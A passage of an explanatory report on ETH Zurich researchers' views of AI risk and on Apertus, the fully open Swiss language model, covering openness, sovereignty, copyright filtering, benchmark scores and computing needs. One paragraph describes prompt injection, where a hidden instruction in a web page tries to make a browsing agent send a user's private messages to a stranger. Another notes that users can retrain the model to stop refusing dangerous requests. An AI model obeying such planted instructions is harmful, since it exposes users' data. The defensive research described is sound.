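- a global fund to give poorer countries access to computing power and other resources
- a framework for governing and sharing data
- a small AI office within the UN

The body said that governments might need an institution to monitor AI and verify compliance if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend a new international agency with enforcement powers. This position is more open to international controls than Krause's comments on the pause. However, the report was a compromise between nearly 40 members, who expressed broad agreement with the text and did not have to endorse every point.

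Krause was also a senior adviser to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and to its May 2024 interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 report covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as bias and unreliable answers. Its disclaimer says that it does not represent the views of any particular adviser or writer. So although Krause helped with a serious review of these risks, his participation does not show that he had abandoned his 2023 opinion. He is not among the senior advisers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which does not explain the change.

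### Other professors at ETH Zurich

Florian Tramèr, who works on computer security at ETH Zurich, has taken extreme risks more seriously in public than Krause did in 2023. He was in the writing group for both the interim and the 2025 safety reports. In *Florian Tramer*, an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, he argued that AI systems can gain new abilities suddenly, which makes their development hard to predict, so researchers should think about threats to humanity's survival before those threats fully appear. He thought this research could also help with present problems such as misinformation and automated weapons, so he did not see a strict choice between working on present and future threats.

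Tramèr asked how people could test a system that is better than they are. Tests normally compare a model's answers with correct ones, but examiners may not know the correct answers to questions beyond human ability. He also wanted outside experts to be able to inspect AI systems for security flaws and misalignment, since computer security researchers have often found serious faults that developers missed. Krause and Ilic also valued openness, but they discussed it mainly as a way to find bias and make models more trustworthy.

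Tramèr also asked whether developers could build "security boundaries" that let an AI system use some abilities and block others. He later wrote a paper with five colleagues on protecting AI agents that browse the web, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which is listed in ELLIS's *Publications*. An attacker may hide an instruction in a page that such an agent reads, for example to send the user's private messages to a stranger. This is already a security problem, and better boundaries could also help contain more capable systems.

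Elliott Ash, who works on law, economics and data science at ETH Zurich, led research on human-AI alignment with EPFL's Caglar Gulcehre in the first phase of the Swiss AI Initiative. Tramèr led the initiative's work on the security and privacy of language models with Carmela Troncoso, also of EPFL. These roles do not show how likely Ash or Tramèr thinks an AI catastrophe is.

The Swiss AI Initiative lists Klimovic under the ETH AI Center. It names Tramèr and Ash only as leaders of research areas, so their membership of the center is unconfirmed. She is due to speak on 10 December with Kaplan, who is known for research on "scaling laws", which helped developers predict how models improve with more data and computing power. None of the questions ETH Zurich has announced for their conversation is directly about loss of control, though the event's description includes the safety of highly capable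 systems.

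## Their case for open models and Swiss AI sovereignty

Krause and Ilic advised the team behind Apertus, the language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released on 2 September 2025. Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at the ETH AI Center, leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. Supporters give four main reasons for the project: outsiders can inspect an open model, its developers can show they followed the law, the work trains specialists, and Switzerland becomes less dependent on foreign companies.

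### What "open" and "sovereign" mean

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Developers can share more or less of their work:

- **Closed model:** users send requests to the company's servers and see only the answers. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples.
- **Open-weight model:** anyone can download the weights, run them and adapt them, but the developer may keep the training data and code secret. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples.
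- **Fully open model:** the developer also publishes the training code, the documentation, and the training data or the means to rebuild it. Apertus is one example, and OLMo, from the American nonprofit Ai2, is another.

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to build, inspect and run AI under its own law without needing a foreign supplier's consent. People disagree about how much this includes. In its *Position der Digitalen Gesellschaft zur Digitalen Souveränität* (2025), the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft includes everything from mining raw materials to controlling AI systems, and concludes that Switzerland needs partners. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) defines digital sovereignty as cooperation and freedom of choice, not self-sufficiency.

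It helps to separate control of data, the ability to build and inspect models, and independence in chips and computing power:

| Kind of sovereignty | Closed model on a foreign company's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Apertus on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to build and inspect | No | Partly: users can test and adapt the model but cannot see its training data | Yes, for those with enough expertise and computing power |
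| Independence in chips and computing power | No | No | No |

Jaggi told the Swiss software company ti&m that Apertus is the same as open-weight models in accessibility, adaptability and practical use. A Swiss hospital that only wants to keep its records in-house could therefore use a downloaded American or Chinese model. The main argument for a Swiss model is thus being able to build and inspect it.

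Control over data also depends on where a model runs. Amazon and Microsoft offer Apertus on their cloud services, where users again have to trust a foreign company. A new supercomputer in Arlesheim, near Basel, gives companies and public authorities another way to run AI without sending data abroad, according to Netzwoche's *AI-Supercomputer im Baselbiet nimmt Betrieb auf* (2026).

### What the Apertus team has published

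Apertus comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team published the weights, the training code, the tests, earlier versions of the models saved during training, and scripts for rebuilding the data. The license allows commercial use.

These details let outsiders check some of the developers' statements. The technical report, *Apertus*, estimates that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations. The model learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token:

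6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The two numbers are close. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same check for its closed models, because the company does not publish their size or the amount of training data.

The OSAI Index, an outside assessment of how open AI models are, found weights from many stages of training and well-documented code for the first version. It also noted the lack of a peer-reviewed paper, but *Apertus* later appeared at a major language technology conference in July 2026.

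The three institutions released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It is the original model with further training, and it can also process images and audio. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's description on the download site Hugging Face, calls it fully open. However, the team still planned to publish the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate versions "in the coming weeks", so version 1.5 was less open at release than this label suggests.

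### What Krause, Ilic and Schlag have said

Krause made his clearest argument for openness in the 2023 interview about a pause, when he said outsiders need to know a model's training data to understand its flaws. Open weights alone would not satisfy him, since they do not include that data.

The evidence for Krause's views on a Swiss model is weaker. *Compliant by design*, an undated article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), names him as its expert but does not quote him. It warns that whole economies will depend on language models and that there are few alternatives to American and Chinese ones. It also wrongly calls Apertus the first fully open large language model, though the Apertus technical report names several earlier open projects.

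In 2023 Ilic wanted public researchers to train new models openly and to serve languages that large companies neglect. In November 2025 he said Switzerland would need much more computing power.

Schlag has made the most detailed case. In the September 2025 release statement, *Apertus*, he described the Apertus model as "built for the public good". In a talk on 21 April 2026, Schlag (2026) called dependence on a few foreign providers a strategic risk, because a model's developer controls its behavior and the company running it can see users' data. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, from May, Schlag (2026) gave five reasons for building a Swiss model: legal transparency, freedom to set research priorities, reproducible science, control over where the model runs, and teaching.

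### Inspection and misuse

If Apertus gives biased answers about a minority, researchers can search the training data for a likely source, test earlier versions of the model to see when the bias appeared, and train a small model without the suspect texts. They could not do this with an open-weight model whose training data is secret. Someone still has to do the work, though, and few organizations could repeat the full training, which took about 6 million GPU hours.

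Openness also lets outsiders see how the developers chose the model's values. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven articles on principles such as personal autonomy and sustainability. During training, Apertus answered questions on controversial issues, another AI model scored the answers against the charter, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the scoring model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can read the charter, but outsiders cannot inspect all the data that taught Qwen how to interpret it. The values of Apertus, a fully open model, therefore depend partly on a Chinese model that is not fully open.

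The public also had little say in the charter. The developers surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found 97 percent agreement on average. But Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed Schlag, write that the scientists want to keep decisions about the project independent of politics. Citizens can see the developers' decisions but have no formal way to change them.

The openness that helps researchers also helps people who want to misuse the model. They can download it, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it where nobody can monitor them. The developers can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one. They already have this problem with personal data. The developers respond to deletion requests by updating their filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to replace their copies every six months but cannot force them to.

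Before the first release, the team tested Apertus by hand on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and medical disinformation. It found room for improvement but no reason to delay. The tests covered the models as released, not versions that a hostile user had retrained. The additional danger from retrained versions is probably small for now, because such a user could download a more capable open-weight model instead, though this reason will become weaker if Apertus catches up with those models.

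### Legal compliance and performance

The Apertus team trained only on publicly available data. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list which pages automated programs may copy. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to web pages that others had copied in earlier years. If a newspaper had blocked AI companies in 2024, for example, the team also removed its articles from a 2019 copy of the web. According to Schlag, the filtering removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the rest.

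The team's measures against memorization also protect copyrighted texts. A model normally learns from its mistakes in predicting every token, but the "Goldfish" method ignores the mistakes on some tokens during training, so the model does not learn a complete passage and has to guess the missing parts. In the team's tests, this strongly reduced word-for-word copying, even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times.

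These are serious efforts, and two advisers came from the Swiss law firm Vischer, but the claim that Apertus complies with the EU's AI Act is mostly the developers' own assessment. Only Apertus meets the requirements in Schlag's comparison, but he compared it only with models from large AI companies such as Meta and OpenAI, not with other fully open models. Authors who do not want the team to use their work must opt out, and the team does not pay those whose work it uses.

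Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that excluding data makes a model less capable. This probably explains only part of Apertus's weakness. The larger Apertus model scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is similar to the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2022, while GPT-5 scored over 92 percent. Openness cannot account for the whole gap, because OLMo 2 is also fully open and did about 8 percent better than Apertus with fewer than half as many parameters. Apertus's stricter data rules and its team's decision to use 40 percent non-English data may account for some of the difference from OLMo 2.

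Jaggi said that fully open models in general are a few months behind open-weight models, which are a few months behind the best commercial ones. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models. Magnolfi's estimate fits the test results better than Jaggi's general one.

In September 2026, Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* assessed the model's first year. Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, though some downloads may go unused and one organization may download the model many times. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 adapted versions, which are better evidence of use.

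Apertus was best at translation. The canton of Ticino uses it for administrative documents, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. The largest Apertus model remained well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy also found it weaker at tasks that take an AI agent several steps.

The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool that answers questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and was more likely to refuse when it lacked information. But it was still worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources, and Liip had not used it for clients.

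A model two years behind can still translate a residence permit well, but it is a poor choice for complicated programming. Schlag seems to accept this. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), he said the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and emphasized trust and transparency instead.

### Training specialists

Schlag estimated that about 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 other people contributed. They learned things that are hard to learn from a textbook. For instance, training speed was unpredictable at first, and engineers traced this partly to slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's software.

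This is a good argument for building a model even if few people use it, because students can learn as much from a problem as from a success. However, many of them leave. American technology companies recruit many of the AI specialists trained at ETH Zurich and EPFL, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026). Swiss taxpayers then help train employees for the companies Switzerland wants to depend on less. The published code and documentation remain available, but the benefit to Switzerland depends largely on how many specialists stay, return or start companies there.

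### Sovereign but not autonomous

If an American AI company stopped serving Swiss customers, Ticino could keep translating documents with Apertus on its own computers. Building future versions of Apertus would be harder if Switzerland could not buy chips. Alps has 10,752 processors from Nvidia, an American company whose chips developers use for about 90 percent of the world's AI models, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*.

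Switzerland faced this risk in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced chips that would have affected the country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, but a later government could impose a similar one.

Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, thinks Switzerland can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous, according to Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026). On this view, Switzerland can make its own decisions about AI but still needs foreign suppliers. Marcel Salathé of EPFL similarly told Swissinfo that controlling the whole supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland".

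Schulthess also expects some computing capacity to move abroad. In an interview that Swissinfo reported, he said Switzerland will never run data centers of several hundred megawatts like those of Microsoft and Google. Foreign data centers would suit training on public text better than processing confidential records, but another government could still cut off access during a project.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery doubts that the country can afford sovereign AI in the long term. It told Swissinfo that open-source models such as Apertus offer no extra stability because volunteers around the world maintain them. That describes Apertus poorly, since a team at three public institutions develops it. The Chancellery's concern about money is more convincing. The Alps supercomputer cost about 100 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss AI Initiative's 20 million has to last through 2028. The projects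 need about 10 million more each year for management and energy.

Apertus also competes with other research for time on Alps, which Schulthess said has been fully used from the start. The Swiss Science Council (2026) reported a perception that the Swiss AI Initiative benefits the ETH Domain more than the country as a whole.

### How much computing power Switzerland would need

On 7 November 2025, Swissinfo quoted Ilic as saying that in the next ten years Switzerland would probably need "20 to 100 times more computing power than we have today". This corresponds to the following annual growth:

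- 20 times in ten years: 20^(1/10) ≈ 1.35, or 35 percent a year
- 100 times in ten years: 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.58, or 58 percent a year

The largest AI models have grown much faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train them had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In *Advanced AI*, Juijn identifies this growth as the main cause of recent progress. The rate may have changed since 2024, but if it stayed at fourfold a year, the leading developers would use 20 times as much computation after about two years and 100 times as much after a little over three.

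After three years, the leading companies' training runs would be 64 times larger, while Swiss computing power would have grown only 2.5 to 4 times. The gap would be 16 to 26 times as wide as at the start. Even if Swiss computing power grew fourfold, Ilic's higher figure, the gap would narrow only if the companies' training runs grew by less than 58 percent a year.

The comparison is inexact because Ilic meant a country's total computing power, while Epoch AI measured single training runs. Switzerland could use more of Alps for one model. The team estimates that it could train the larger Apertus in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. All the chips in Alps running for a full year could do more than ten times as much work, but weather forecasts and other research would have to stop, and Switzerland could make this increase only once.

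Electricity is another limit. At 560 watts per chip, the figure assumed in the technical report, the chips in Alps need about 6 megawatts. With the same chips, 20 to 100 times as much computing power would take 120 to 600 megawatts, and the upper end would require the kind of data center that Schulthess ruled out. If future chips did ten times as much work for the same electricity, the range would fall to 12 to 60 megawatts.

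Joshua Tan, who helps provide public access to Apertus, supports an "Airbus for AI", in which countries would pool their efforts as European states did to build aircraft. This would help, but if ten countries each contributed a computer like Alps, the tenfold increase in computing power would match less than two years of growth at the leading companies.

The Apertus team is therefore trying to get more out of the computers it has. Jaggi said the next major version would use a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Schlag said in May that this version, Apertus 2.0, could be up to ten times larger without costing more to run, and he expected it in 2026. By September, the official plan was to release it in 2027. The team also trains small models to imitate large ones, which Schlag says is about ten times more efficient.

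Such methods can make Apertus good enough for more tasks, even if it falls further behind the best models. Swiss organizations that need the most capable AI for programming or scientific research would still have to use foreign models.
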